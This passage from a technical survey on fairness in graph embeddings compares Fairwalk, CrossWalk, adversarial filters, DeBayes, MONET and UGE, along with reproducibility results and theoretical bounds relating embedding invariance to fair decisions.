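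The closeness score can't detect other groups beyond the reach of the short walks. If a node is so deep inside its group that none of its neighbours' walks leave the group, every m(u) in the formula is zero and the new weights are zero divided by zero. The published pseudocode doesn't handle this case, so a programmer has to add a rule for it or use longer walks.

CrossWalk also differs from Fairwalk when there are many groups. If a user has friends in their own group and in four others, the next step of a Fairwalk walk stays in the user's group with probability 0.2, while in CrossWalk that probability is 1 − α, however many other groups there are.

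### What CrossWalk tries to equalise

Khajehnejad and colleagues aim to keep disparity low rather than to hide the attribute. They define disparity as the variance of Qᵢ over the groups, where Qᵢ is how well an algorithm that uses the embeddings performs for group i. In node classification, Qᵢ is the accuracy within the group. In influence maximization, which picks a few people to receive a message so that it spreads as far as possible, Qᵢ is the share of group i that the message reaches.

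They describe low disparity as a form of demographic parity. That fits influence maximization, where being reached is the benefit, but it doesn't fit accuracy. In the earlier loan example, the parity gap was zero even though accuracy was 0.6 for one group and 1.0 for the other.

Khajehnejad and colleagues tested CrossWalk on two real networks and two synthetic ones. One real network was of Facebook friendships at Rice University, with a group of 344 students aged 20 and a group of 97 students aged 18 or 19. The other was a Twitter network of 3,560 users, of whom 2,598 were politically neutral, 782 liberal and 180 conservative. They report that CrossWalk had lower disparity than Fairwalk in influence maximization, in link prediction and in predicting a student's college, with a small loss in performance. On Twitter, Fairwalk made a message's reach less equal than plain DeepWalk did, while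 CrossWalk made it more equal and also reached more people.

In the Rice network, about 63% of the younger students' friendships are with the older group, but only 11% of the older students' friendships are with the younger one. For predicting colleges, Khajehnejad and colleagues set α to 0.5, which makes older students' walks cross between groups far more often and younger students' walks cross somewhat less. With two groups, α = 0.5 also gives the same chance of crossing as Fairwalk at every node that has friends in both groups. Any advantage over Fairwalk in that test must therefore come from the preference for neighbours near the border. The test is also small, with only 97 students in the smaller group.

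### Attempts to reproduce CrossWalk

Several teams repeated the CrossWalk experiments for the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, a yearly event in which volunteers re-run published work. Most participants in the challenge were students doing it for a course (Sinha, Bleeker and colleagues, 2023, *ML Reproducibility Challenge 2022*). Two of the CrossWalk studies appeared at NeurIPS 2023 and reached different conclusions.

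*[Re] CrossWalk* rebuilt the method from scratch because the original code lacked documentation and some of the experiments. It reproduced the claim that the embeddings preserve the graph's structure. It reproduced the fairness claim for node classification and influence maximization but not for link prediction. The published parameters did not always give similar results.

*Reproducibility study of the Fairness-enhanced Node Representation Learning* found results that agree with the original and concluded that CrossWalk reduces disparity. It also reports that the original paper left out key parameters, and that the randomness of the walks makes it hard to say how closely the results match. Zila, Gerbscheid and colleagues (2023), in *[Re] On the reproducibility of "CrossWalk* published a third attempt. The claim about link prediction is therefore the weakest of the original fairness claims,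 although Rahman and colleagues designed Fairwalk for that task.

### The same method can hide or expose the attribute

Some values of α make CrossWalk's walks cross between groups less often than uniform walks, which can strengthen the group signal the method was meant to weaken. In the imaginary network, setting α to 0.01 raises the share of own-group nodes within ten steps from 68% to 95%.

In *Fairness Through Controlled (Un)Awareness in Node Embeddings*, Vetter, Forth and colleagues (2024) measured this on nine graphs taken from the Pokec social network. They divided the graphs into three kinds according to where the users lived.

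| Kind of graph | Users | Location groups |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct: small towns far apart | 2,504 to 24,228 | 3 to 8 |
| Semi-distinct: clusters of neighbouring towns, with the clusters far apart | 9,240 to 35,086 | 4 to 14 |
| Mixed: adjacent districts of one city | 15,677 to 49,222 | 5 to 12 |

In each graph, they treated either location or age (16–18, 19–21, and 22 or older) as the sensitive attribute and used the other as a control, to see how much useful information the embeddings kept. They tried 875 combinations of settings for node2vec and CrossWalk. They then predicted both attributes from the embeddings with label propagation, a simple classifier that spreads known labels to nodes with similar embeddings, given the labels of half the nodes.

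With α = 0.99 and an exponent of 15, location was harder to predict than from plain node2vec embeddings, and with α = 0.01 and an exponent of 1, it was easier. Both results held for all three kinds of graph, and node2vec's own p and q made little difference. No setting mixed the embeddings of towns that were far apart, probably because too few friendships connected them. Reweighting can make a walk follow existing links between groups more often, but it can't add links.

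Vetter and colleagues show their F1 scores only in charts. Forth had earlier published numbers from a similar experiment in a bachelor thesis at Goethe University Frankfurt, *Systematic Evaluation of Graph Sampling Methods*. The experiment used three smaller Pokec graphs, with age as the sensitive attribute and location as the prediction target. The table gives the lowest and highest F1 scores over all the settings Forth tried.

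| Graph | Identifying users aged 20–22, node2vec | Identifying users aged 20–22, CrossWalk | Predicting location, node2vec | Predicting location, CrossWalk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct, 3,156 users | 0.41–0.49 | 0.08–0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Semi-distinct, 10,812 users | 0.48–0.53 | 0.09–0.80 | 0.76–0.77 | 0.69–0.76 |
| Mixed, 16,695 users | 0.37–0.41 | 0.12–0.67 | 0.45–0.46 | 0.37–0.45 |

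Depending on its settings, CrossWalk made this age group either almost impossible to identify or much easier to identify than node2vec did. Location prediction worsened far less, and hardly at all in the distant towns, where a person's friendships alone are nearly enough to identify their town.

Users aged 20–22 made up 19% of the first graph, so random guessing in proportion to the group's size would give an F1 of about 0.19. The score of 0.08 is below that because the classifier rarely identified the group correctly. Neither study tried a stronger classifier, which might still recover the information from the embeddings, so the low scores don't show that it is gone.

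Vetter and colleagues also found a conflict between hiding the attribute and treating groups equally. The settings that hid location hid it better for small groups than for large ones, which raised the variance of the F1 scores across groups, while the settings that exposed location lowered the variance by making every group easy to identify. They count this lower variance as a gain in distributive justice, but the scores measure how well a program can predict where people live, so being equally easy to identify benefits people only if identification helps them. They warn that someone could use CrossWalk to identify members of a minority more reliably, though that person would already need to know the sensitive attributes in the data.

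Both the hiding and the exposing settings made the control attribute harder to predict, and no setting of CrossWalk beat plain node2vec on it.

### Fairwalk and CrossWalk in 2026

*k-hop Fairness* (2026) compared both methods with node2vec on link prediction. In the table, the gaps range from 0 to 1, and lower is better.

| Graph | Embedding | Parity gap | Equal opportunity gap | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
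| PolBlogs | node2vec | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.76 |
| PolBlogs | Fairwalk | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| PolBlogs | CrossWalk | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.68 |
| Pokec | node2vec | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Pokec | Fairwalk | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.77 |

On the political blogs, Fairwalk and CrossWalk both cut node2vec's parity gap by about 60%, but they lost about a third of its advantage over random guessing in link prediction. Graph neural networks in the same test predicted links more accurately than all three methods. CrossWalk is more complex than Fairwalk but showed no clear gain over it there, and its equal opportunity gap was larger. On Pokec, Fairwalk made little difference.

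## How can a fairness term remove the attribute from an unsupervised embedding?

Fairwalk and CrossWalk change the random walks but not the model or its loss. Four other methods change the model or the loss, and all four use the sensitive attribute during training. Compositional filters add a penalty when a second model can predict the attribute from the embeddings. DeBayes uses a prior to account for the links within groups, so that the embeddings don't have to. MONET projects the attribute out of the embeddings during training. UGE reweights the links to approximate a graph that the attribute never influenced.

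### Compositional filters: an adversary for each attribute

In 2019, Bose and Hamilton wanted their imaginary button for ignoring gender to work for any combination of attributes. K attributes have 2ᴷ combinations, so training a separate model for each soon becomes impractical. They trained one filter per attribute instead. A filter is a small neural network that turns an embedding into another embedding of the same length. To hide a set S of attributes for user u, the system averages the outputs of the matching filters:

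z = (1/|S|) Σₖ fₖ(embedding of u), with k running over the attributes in S.

Each attribute k also has a discriminator Dₖ, a network that predicts the attribute from z. The loss for each link is

L = L_edge + λ Σₖ log Dₖ(z, aₖ).

L_edge is low when the model scores the real link above randomly drawn false ones. Dₖ(z, aₖ) is the probability the discriminator assigns to the user's true value aₖ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The paper's formula sums log Dₖ over every possible value of the attribute. That would reward a discriminator for assigning every value the same probability, so it is presumably a mistake.

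Training repeats three steps:

1. Draw the set S at random, including each attribute with probability 0.5.
2. Keep the discriminators fixed, and adjust the embeddings and filters to lower L.
3. Keep the embeddings and filters fixed, and adjust the discriminators to raise L, which makes their predictions better.

Bose and Hamilton updated the discriminators five times for every update of the embeddings, because fewer updates gave too weak a signal. Randomly drawing which filters to average matters because the output of the age filter may still reveal gender, and averaging it with the output of the gender filter would then bring gender back. With random draws, the discriminators test many such averages during training.

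Lowering the penalty lowers the mutual information I(z; a) if the discriminator is optimal, meaning that it outputs the true probability of each group given the embedding. The average of log D is then at its maximum and equals I(z; a) − H(a), where H(a), the entropy of the attribute, depends only on the sizes of the groups. Bose and Hamilton prove that I(z; a) approaches zero as λ grows without limit, provided that the networks have enough capacity and the discriminator reaches its optimum at every stage.

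A real discriminator is not optimal, so its average log-probability is lower than the optimum and the penalty understates how much information about the attribute remains in the embedding. Training can then lower the penalty by removing that information or by changing its form until the discriminator no longer detects it.

### What the filters removed and what they cost

Bose and Hamilton tested the filters on MovieLens-1M, which contains about a million film ratings by 6,040 users. The table shows how well a new classifier predicted each attribute from the finished embeddings, measured by AUC for gender and accuracy for the other two.

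| Attribute | No adversary | Adversary for this attribute only | Compositional filters | Always naming the largest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.712 | 0.532 | 0.511 | 0.5 |
| Age group | 0.412 | 0.333 | 0.313 | 0.367 |
| Occupation | 0.146 | 0.131 | 0.121 | 0.126 |

The new classifier could recover almost no information about gender from the filtered embeddings. For age, it did worse than always guessing the largest age group. Occupation was hard to predict from the start, so there was little to remove. The filters did slightly better than separate adversaries, and Bose and Hamilton explain this by correlations among the three attributes.

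Rating predictions became worse, with root mean squared error (how many stars a prediction is typically off by) rising from 0.865 to 1.01. Bose and Hamilton describe the loss as roughly 10%, but this increase is about 17%.

Freebase15k-237, a graph of 14,940 entities joined by facts about them, has no sensitive attributes, so Bose and Hamilton used its three most common entity labels, such as being an award nominee, as stand-ins. The filters failed to remove these labels from the embeddings.

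| Freebase15k-237 | No adversary | Separate adversaries | Compositional filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC for label 1 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| AUC for label 2 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| AUC for label 3 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Mean rank of the correct answer (lower is better) | 285 | 320 | 542 |

The filters hid the labels only a little better than separate adversaries did, and the correct answer fell much further down the ranking. Bose and Hamilton were not surprised, because an entity's type is presumably very relevant to the facts the model has to predict. An embedding that contained no information about type would therefore be much less useful. The same conflict arises in a social network when people choose their friends by the sensitive attribute.

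Their third test checked whether the filters work for combinations of attributes that training never included. It used a graph of 366,797 Reddit users and the communities in which they commented. The ten "sensitive" attributes recorded whether a user had commented in each of ten popular communities. Bose and Hamilton withheld a tenth of the 1,024 possible combinations from training. The new classifier's average AUC was only about 0.025 higher, and so less fair, on the withheld combinations than on the others. But on this graph the filters hid the attributes less well than separate adversaries did.

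### Recovering the attribute after adversarial training

The evidence against trusting an adversary comes mainly from work on text. In the 2018 experiment described earlier, Elazar and Goldberg trained a new classifier that recovered race from tweet representations even though the adversary's accuracy had fallen to chance. They repeated the test with other combinations of task and attribute. Every attribute had two equally common values, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

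| Main task and hidden attribute | New classifier, no adversary | New classifier, after adversarial training | Signal removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 59% |
| Whether a tweet mentions another user, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 39% |
| Whether a tweet mentions another user, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 16% |
| Whether a tweet mentions another user, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 22% |

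The last column compares the two accuracies after subtracting 50 points from each. The adversaries ended near 50% accuracy in all four cases, which did not reveal that most of the signal for gender and age remained in the embeddings.

Elazar and Goldberg then tried to strengthen the adversary. They gave it up to 8,000 hidden units, compared with 300 in the new classifier, raised the weight of its penalty, and trained several adversaries at once from different starting points. Each change helped somewhat, but none removed all the information. With a penalty weight above 5, training on the main task became so unstable that accuracy never rose above 50%. Restarting the adversary at intervals, giving it more layers, or adding random noise during training did not help further.

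*Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports the same pattern in models that predict age and use an adversary to suppress other attributes. The adversary's predictions became less and less correlated with those attributes during training, but a logistic regression trained afterwards still recovered a considerable part of the signal.

For graph embeddings, the results depend on the strength of the penalty, λ. In 2020, Buyl and De Bie ran the compositional filters on their co-authorship network with λ up to 100. The filters seemed to hide the authors' continents even from a non-linear support vector machine (SVM), which classifies each node by its similarity to labelled ones. But link prediction became much less accurate, and Buyl and De Bie suggest that the adversarial term makes training unstable.

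Wang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Unbiased Graph Embedding with Biased Graph Observations*, found that the filters removed much less information about region on Pokec-z. They combined the filters with four embedding models and trained a logistic regression to predict region from the embeddings. With random embeddings, the regression was right 50% of the time. The table reports link quality as NDCG@10, which is higher when a user's true links rank near the top of a list of 100 candidates.

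| Embedding model | Region accuracy, no filters | Region accuracy, filters | Link quality, no filters | Link quality, filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph attention network (GAT) | 82.0% | 72.2% | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Simplified graph convolution (SGC) | 78.1% | 71.5% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| GCN | 74.5% | 76.9% | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| node2vec | 84.2% | 84.2% | 0.55 | 0.55 |

With GAT and SGC, the filters hid some of the region signal and made link prediction worse. With GCN and node2vec, they hid none of it and changed link prediction very little, probably because the adversary was too weak. Wang and colleagues tried values of λ up to 65, whereas Bose and Hamilton used 1,000 by default. The two losses may have different scales, so the values are not strictly comparable, but a stronger penalty might have hidden more of the signal while harming link prediction more. The filters also had to hide gender,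 region and age together in this test, which is harder than hiding region alone.

More recent work mostly uses adversaries inside a node classifier, an approach that *Say No to the Discrimination* (2020) developed. *Fairness and/or Privacy on Social Graphs* (2025) reports that such adversaries could make predictions fairer but had no significant overall effect on the models' vulnerability to privacy attacks, which depended more on the choice of network. *Learning Fair Graph Representations with Multi-view Information Bottleneck* (2025) attributes leftover sensitive information to the use of a single embedding, in which signals from features, links and message passing become hard to separate.

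### DeBayes: let the prior explain the groups

DeBayes avoids an adversary altogether. Buyl and De Bie built it in 2020 on Conditional Network Embedding (CNE), a method that treats link prediction as a case of Bayes' rule:

P(G | Z) = P(Z | G) · P(G) / P(Z),

where G is the graph, Z the matrix of embeddings and P(G) the prior. P(Z | G) is high when linked nodes lie close together and unlinked nodes lie further apart. For a single pair of nodes, the rule becomes

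odds of a link = prior odds × F,

where F is above 1 if the two embeddings are close and below 1 if they are far apart. Training looks for the embeddings that make the observed graph most probable. Anything that the prior already explains, the embeddings can leave out.

Plain CNE uses an oblivious prior, which knows how many links each node has but not the node's group. DeBayes trains with a biased prior, which also knows how many of those links go to each group. For every node u and every group s, the biased prior satisfies

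Σᵥ P(u and v are linked) = number of u's neighbours in s, with v running over the nodes in s.

Many priors meet these conditions. Buyl and De Bie take the one with maximum entropy, which adds no further assumptions about the graph.

Suppose the two groups in the earlier imaginary network, where nine of everyone's ten friends are in their own group, have 100 people each. The oblivious prior gives every pair a probability of 10/199, or about 5%. The real rates are 9/99, or about 9%, within a group and 1% across groups. To make up the difference, the embeddings must separate the groups enough to make the odds of friendship about ten times higher for the average same-group pair than for the average mixed pair. The biased prior starts at 9% and 1%, so the embeddings only have to encode which members of each group are friends.

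After training, DeBayes switches to the oblivious prior to predict links, because the biased prior would still favour pairs within a group. The table shows the effect for two people whose embeddings give F = 4.

| Prior at prediction | Predicted chance of a link, same group | Predicted chance of a link, different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Biased | 29% | 4% |
| Oblivious | 17% | 17% |

The swap gives equal scores to pairs whose embeddings are equally close, whatever their groups, except that an oblivious prior still gives well-connected people higher scores. If men have twice as many friends as women, for example, pairs of men start with higher scores. For such graphs, Buyl and De Bie propose a prior based only on the total number of links.

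One prior can cover several attributes, since each adds its own conditions. But too many conditions can determine the whole graph and leave nothing for the embeddings to represent. Attributes with many values, such as exact age, also need to be grouped into brackets, because every value adds a condition for every node.

DeBayes has no penalty weight to tune, so the prior determines how much of the attribute it removes. DeBayes hid the attributes on film ratings, but on the co-authorship network a non-linear probe could still recover each author's continent. One likely reason is that the biased prior records how many co-authors a person has on each continent but not who they are. The embeddings must still place close collaborators together, and these usually work on the same continent. This would produce many small clusters, each mostly from one continent. No straight boundary divides such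 clusters by continent, but a non-linear classifier can learn the continent of each one.

In *All of the Fairness for Edge Prediction with Optimal Transport*, Laclau, Redko and colleagues (2020) separately tested DeBayes on three graphs. They measured representation bias with logistic regression, where a score of 0.5 is chance level.

| Graph and attribute | Representation bias, CNE | Representation bias, DeBayes | Link AUC, CNE | Link AUC, DeBayes |
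|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolBlogs, party | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Facebook, gender | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| DBLP co-authorship network, continent | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The result for the political blogs is the most informative because a linear probe had little to find in the other two graphs. On the blogs, DeBayes removed about 70% of the signal above chance and lost some accuracy in link prediction. In the same test, adding random links between the parties before running node2vec brought representation bias to a similar level, 0.63, but cut the link AUC to 0.53, barely better than guessing. DeBayes therefore did much more than obscure the graph's structure. But its representation bias of 0.64 may understate what the embeddings reveal, because logistic regression is the kind of probe that failed to detect the remaining signal in Buyl and De Bie's own co-authorship experiment.

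Researchers disagree about how well DeBayes works on large graphs. Buyl and De Bie argue that the extra conditions on the prior increase computation only by a constant factor. Wang and colleagues report that they left DeBayes out of their experiments because computing the prior did not scale and the resulting embeddings predicted links little better than random ones, but they give no figures. Their Pokec graphs have more than 66,000 nodes each, while the largest graph in the original DeBayes experiments had 3,980.

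### MONET: make the embedding orthogonal to the attribute

Palowitch and Perozzi (2019), in *MONET*, gave each node two embeddings, one for its sensitive attributes (its "metadata") and one for everything else about its links (its "topology"). They built the method on GloVe, a technique for word vectors that also works on random walks. GloVe counts how often nodes i and j occur near each other in the walks, written Cᵢⱼ, and fits the embeddings so that their product predicts log Cᵢⱼ. With the attribute embeddings added, the loss is

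Σ f(Cᵢⱼ) · (aᵢ + bⱼ + Uᵢ·Vⱼ + Xᵢ·Yⱼ − log Cᵢⱼ)².

U and V are the topology embeddings, and X and Y are computed from the attributes alone. The terms aᵢ and bⱼ are per-node adjustments, and f limits the influence of very frequent pairs. The final topology embedding is W = U + V, and the attribute embedding is Z = X + Y.

Palowitch and Perozzi prove that Xᵢ·Yⱼ generally leaves some of the attribute's effect in W. The loss depends only on the sum of the two products, so it is just as low if part of the group effect sits in U and V. They define metadata leakage as ‖ZᵀW‖², the sum of the squared dot products between every column of Z and every column of W, and show that its expected value stays above zero during ordinary training.

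MONET therefore removes the overlap at every training step. It computes Q, a set of perpendicular unit vectors that span the columns of Z, and replaces W with

W⊥ = (I − QQᵀ) W,

where I is the identity matrix. It applies the same projection to each update of W, so training can't put the overlap back. The leakage is then exactly zero, apart from rounding.

Suppose there are four blogs, two liberal and two conservative, and Z is +1 for the liberal blogs and −1 for the conservative ones. One entry of the topology embedding is 3 for one liberal blog, 1 for the other, and −1 for both conservative blogs, so the liberal average is 2 and the conservative average is −1. The projection subtracts 1.5 from the liberal values and adds 1.5 to the conservative ones. This moves each group's average halfway towards the other, so both become 0.5.

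| Blog | Before projection | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Liberal 2 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Conservative 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Conservative 2 | −1 | 0.5 |

Both groups now average 0.5. The projection equalises the group averages in every entry of the embedding, so a linear probe's average score is the same for liberal and conservative blogs. But the liberal blogs are now exactly 1 away from 0.5, while the conservative blogs are at 0.5, so a probe that can measure the distance from 0.5 classifies all four blogs correctly. The projection still leaves differences in the groups' spread, shape and clusters.

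Palowitch and Perozzi tested MONET on a network of 1,107 political blogs, half liberal and half conservative. A linear SVM predicted a blog's political side from MONET's embeddings no better than from random numbers. A non-linear SVM did better than chance with every set of embeddings they trained, including MONET's, though it was least accurate with MONET's. They leave guarantees against non-linear recovery of the attribute to future work.

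The leakage scores from the same experiment look more dramatic.

| Method | Metadata leakage |
|---|---|
| GloVe | 6,503 |
| GloVe with an adversary | 4,430 |
| DeepWalk | 2,670 |
| GloVe with separate attribute embeddings, no projection | 2,103 |
| Random numbers | 283 |
| MONET | 0.021 |

The leakage scores can be misleading. Random numbers contain no information about party, yet they score more than 10,000 times as high as MONET, from which a non-linear probe could still predict party. Leakage measures one linear overlap and grows with the size of the numbers in the embedding. It is also computed from Z for the methods that have attribute embeddings and from the raw attributes for the rest. The linear SVM is a better guide. It predicted party nearly as well from GloVe with separate attribute embeddings as from plain GloVe, although adding those embeddings cut the leakage score to a third.

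Both the linear and the non-linear probe recovered more of the party signal from the adversarial version of GloVe, which used a two-layer discriminator, than from MONET. This adds to the evidence that an adversary can leave much of the signal in a graph embedding.

A second experiment tested how the projection affects accuracy. It simulated an attack on a film recommender in which 5% of the users in a MovieLens graph worked together to link a target film to ten others. The attribute to remove was the number of known attackers who had rated each film, and only half of the attackers were known. With MONET, fewer than one of the ten planted films remained among the target's 20 nearest neighbours, while about half or more remained with the other methods. MONET's nearest-neighbour rankings were at least 8.5 times as accurate as random ones and about as accurate as DeepWalk's. A simpler method,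 which subtracts a single "attack direction" from the finished embeddings, ranked films more accurately than MONET but left about 7.5 planted films among the neighbours.

An engineer can also weaken the projection by using I − λQQᵀ with λ between 0 and 1. Lower values of λ gave more accurate rankings but made the attack more successful. The full projection raised the training time from 357 to 442 seconds.

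### UGE: learn from a graph without the group effect

UGE, short for unbiased graph embedding, starts from a model of how the graph came about. Wang and colleagues assume that two nodes first have some probability P₀ of a link for structural reasons, such as how many links each of them tends to have. Their attributes then multiply that probability by a factor R:

P(u and v are linked) = P₀(u, v) · R(attribute values of u and v).

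R is the share of all links that join nodes with given attribute values, divided by the share of all possible node pairs that have those values. When R is above 1, such pairs link more often than the average pair. R̃ is the same ratio for the non-sensitive attributes alone, and P₀ · R̃ is the probability of a link in a graph that the sensitive attribute never influenced.

Nobody can observe that graph, but we can estimate its loss from the real one. The first version of the method, UGE-W, multiplies the loss for each observed link by R̃/R. Since P₀ · R · (R̃/R) = P₀ · R̃, the weighted loss on the real graph has the same expected value as the ordinary loss on the imagined graph.

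In the imaginary network where 90% of links stay within two equal groups, about half of all possible pairs are within the same group. R is therefore 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 within groups and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 across them. With no other attributes, R̃ is 1, so each same-group link gets a weight of 0.56 and each cross-group link a weight of 5. The two kinds of link then have equal total weight. Fairwalk reaches the same balance in this network by changing the walks, whereas UGE-W works with any embedding model that computes a loss for each link.

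The argument assumes that every pair with the same combination of attribute values gets the same factor, although some people in a group mix much more than others. Wang and colleagues also assume that the sensitive attribute only moved links around and did not change how many links each combination of non-sensitive attributes has. With many attributes, some combinations cover only a few nodes, so they suggest treating the attributes as independent and multiplying their separate factors. In a graph with strong homophily, a few cross-group links get very large weights, which probably makes the result sensitive to which of those links are in the data.

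UGE-W also changes only the loss. A GCN or GAT trained with it still averages features over the original neighbours, and this averaging can bring the group signal back. Wang and colleagues suggest, as future work, networks that average over the inferred bias-free graph instead.

The second version, UGE-R, adds a penalty instead of changing the weights. It averages the predicted scores over all pairs with the same attribute values and over all pairs with the same non-sensitive values, then penalises the difference between the two averages. In the earlier example, where pairs of men average 0.6, pairs of women 0.2 and mixed pairs 0.4, the overall average is about 0.4, so the penalty raises the scores of women's pairs and lowers those of men's pairs. The penalty is a sum over every pair of nodes, so training estimates it from random batches.

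UGE-C combines the weights and the penalty. The next table gives results for hiding region on Pokec-z with the same four embedding models as before. Each cell shows the region classifier's accuracy, then link quality.

| Embedding model | No correction | Weights (UGE-W) | Penalty (UGE-R) | Both (UGE-C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 82.0%, 0.36 | 67.8%, 0.35 | 76.6%, 0.35 | 63.6%, 0.31 |
| SGC | 78.1%, 0.50 | 74.0%, 0.48 | 76.8%, 0.48 | 73.2%, 0.46 |
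| GCN | 74.5%, 0.39 | 58.0%, 0.38 | 61.1%, 0.34 | 49.5%, 0.34 |
| node2vec | 84.2%, 0.55 | 80.1%, 0.48 | 64.9%, 0.54 | 63.7%, 0.45 |

UGE-C brought the classifier down to chance only with GCN. With the other three models, the classifier still identified a user's region 64% to 73% of the time. Wang and colleagues used only a linear classifier, so a stronger one might do better, even on the GCN embeddings. UGE-C reduced link quality moderately, by 7% to 18%.

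Wang and colleagues report that UGE always gave the least biased embeddings in their main comparison, but their fuller results include an exception. With SGC, the compositional filters reduced the accuracy of predicting region to 71.5%, lower than any version of UGE, though they also reduced link quality by twenty per cent. UGE also had an easier task, because it removed one attribute at a time while the filters removed three together. UGE's better trade-off in most cases is therefore plausible, but the experiment does not fairly measure its size.

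### Why surveys classify these methods differently

The surveys disagree about where these methods belong partly because they differ on what counts as data. Laclau and colleagues' 2020 paper classes learning a representation independent of the attribute as pre-processing. That makes sense for someone who trains a classifier on finished embeddings, because the embeddings are the input. Their later survey lists DeBayes as in-processing, which fits the point of view of someone who trains the embeddings. Buyl and De Bie classify it the same way, under the name "algorithmic fairness".

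The survey places MONET among end-to-end models for node classification, next to NIFTY and FairGNN. This is hard to justify because MONET trains on random-walk counts and uses no task labels. The only node classification in the original experiments is the probe that predicts a blog's party. The survey covers graph neural networks in its end-to-end section, and it probably put MONET there because MONET was described as a component for them. For readers who want a method that needs no task labels, MONET belongs with DeBayes.

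UGE is harder to classify as unsupervised or supervised, and Wang and colleagues describe it both ways. They call their setting unsupervised because it needs no node labels, but later call the link-prediction experiments in that setting supervised. One version, UGE-W, changes the loss used to learn the embeddings. The other, UGE-R, penalises gaps between predicted link scores, as an end-to-end link predictor with a fairness term would.

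## Does a fair embedding guarantee fair decisions?

If a fair embedding always led to fair decisions, a designer could remove the attribute once and nobody who used the embedding later would need to think about fairness again. For demographic parity, and under strict conditions, this works. Suppose an embedding z is invariant, so that it has the same distribution in both sensitive groups. Take any classifier that decides from z alone, and let R be the set of embeddings it accepts. Then

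P(ŷ = 1 | s = 0) = P(z ∈ R | s = 0)

= P(z ∈ R | s = 1) = P(ŷ = 1 | s = 1).

The equality on each line holds because the decision depends only on z, and the two lines are equal because z is independent of the group. The parity gap is therefore zero for every such classifier, including one designed to discriminate.

Conversely, if every possible classifier has a parity gap of zero, then an embedding is equally likely to fall in any given set R in both groups, which is what invariance means. A designer who wants to guarantee parity without knowing the classifier therefore needs invariant embeddings.

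Designers of unsupervised embeddings are usually in that position. A social network might use the same vectors to suggest friends this year and to target job advertisements next year. The same argument underlies Bose and Hamilton's single constraint for all of a user's recommendations. In friend recommendation, where both nodes are people, invariance also makes the dyadic parity gap zero over randomly chosen pairs. But many recommenders score only friends of friends, and those pairs are not a random sample.

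The guarantee also requires the classifier to use only the embedding. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with eight people and two yes-or-no features. Each feature is equally common in both groups, but the two features always match in one group and always differ in the other. A classifier that uses both can therefore accept everyone in one group and nobody in the other. A bank that adds one harmless-looking column to an invariant embedding could have the same problem.

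### How much a small leak allows

Real embeddings are only nearly invariant, and the earlier probe scores show how large a parity gap they permit. Suppose a probe guesses which of two groups a node belongs to with balanced accuracy b. Accepting every node it assigns to the first group would produce a parity gap of 2b − 1. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) applies a general upper bound on this gap. No classifier that uses the embeddings can have a parity gap larger than the total variation distance between the two groups' embedding distributions, which equals 2b − 1 for the best possible probe.

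After adversarial training on Elazar and Goldberg's tweets, a new classifier could still guess the author's race correctly 56% of the time, so the representation permits a parity gap of at least 12 percentage points. For the face photographs in *FairSplit*, the linear probe's accuracy of 50–64% corresponds to gaps of 0 to 28 points, but the neural network's accuracy of 89–97% corresponds to gaps of 78 to 94 points.

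An embedding that contains very little information about group membership can still lead to unequal decisions. If two groups are equally large and a yes-or-no signal in the embedding matches a person's group 55% of the time, the signal's mutual information with the group is only 0.7% of the maximum. A classifier that follows this signal would still give one group positive decisions 10 percentage points more often than the other. This is the worst case, and a classifier trained for another task would usually have a smaller gap, unless its label followed the same signal.

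### Equal averages, unequal decisions

MONET makes the groups' average embeddings equal, which is much weaker than invariance. If everyone in group A has the value 0, while half of group B has +1 and half has −1, both groups average 0. A classifier that accepts values above 0.5 then accepts nobody in A and half of B, so the parity gap is 50 percentage points.

An embedding does not have to be invariant for decisions to be fair, either. Suppose one entry of the embedding records a person's group and another, independent of the group, predicts whether they will repay a loan. A classifier that uses only the second entry has no parity gap. Wang and colleagues warn that fair results in one task do not show that an embedding is unbiased, because the same embedding could produce unfair results in another.

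Even with an invariant embedding, decisions can satisfy parity and still give unequal opportunity, as in the earlier loan example. Suppose the embedding is a single number that equals 1 for half of each group. In group A only the people with a 1 repay their loans, and in group B only the people with a 0 do. A bank that approves everyone with a 1 has a parity gap of zero, but it approves every good borrower in A and none in B, so its equal opportunity gap is 100 percentage points.

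### Distance between groups and link scores

Since exact invariance is out of reach, several researchers have proved bounds of the form "if the groups' embeddings are this close, the gap in predictions is at most that large". Li, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *On Dyadic Fairness*, did this for link prediction. They score a pair as vᵀΣu, where v and u are the two embeddings and Σ is a matrix that weights their entries. With the identity matrix, the score is the ordinary dot product. Let δ be the distance between the two groups' average embeddings, Q the greatest length of any embedding, and ‖Σ‖ the most that Σ can stretch a vector. Then

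| average score of same-group pairs − average score of cross-group pairs | ≤ Q · ‖Σ‖ · δ.

The proof relies on the score being linear in each embedding. If p and q are the group averages, the average score is pᵀΣq for a cross-group pair and pᵀΣp for a pair within the first group. Every average in the formula therefore depends only on p and q. With two equal groups and a plain dot product, same-group pairs score exactly δ²/2 higher on average than cross-group pairs. If δ is 0.4 and no embedding is longer than 1, the bound is 0.4 but the actual gap is 0.08, and halving δ would cut the gap to a quarter of that.

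The bound applies to average scores, but a recommender shows only the highest ones. In the earlier example, where every member of A has the value 0 and members of B have +1 or −1, the averages are equal and the gap is zero. But every pair that includes someone from A scores 0, while half of the pairs within B score 1, so the top suggestions would all be between members of B.

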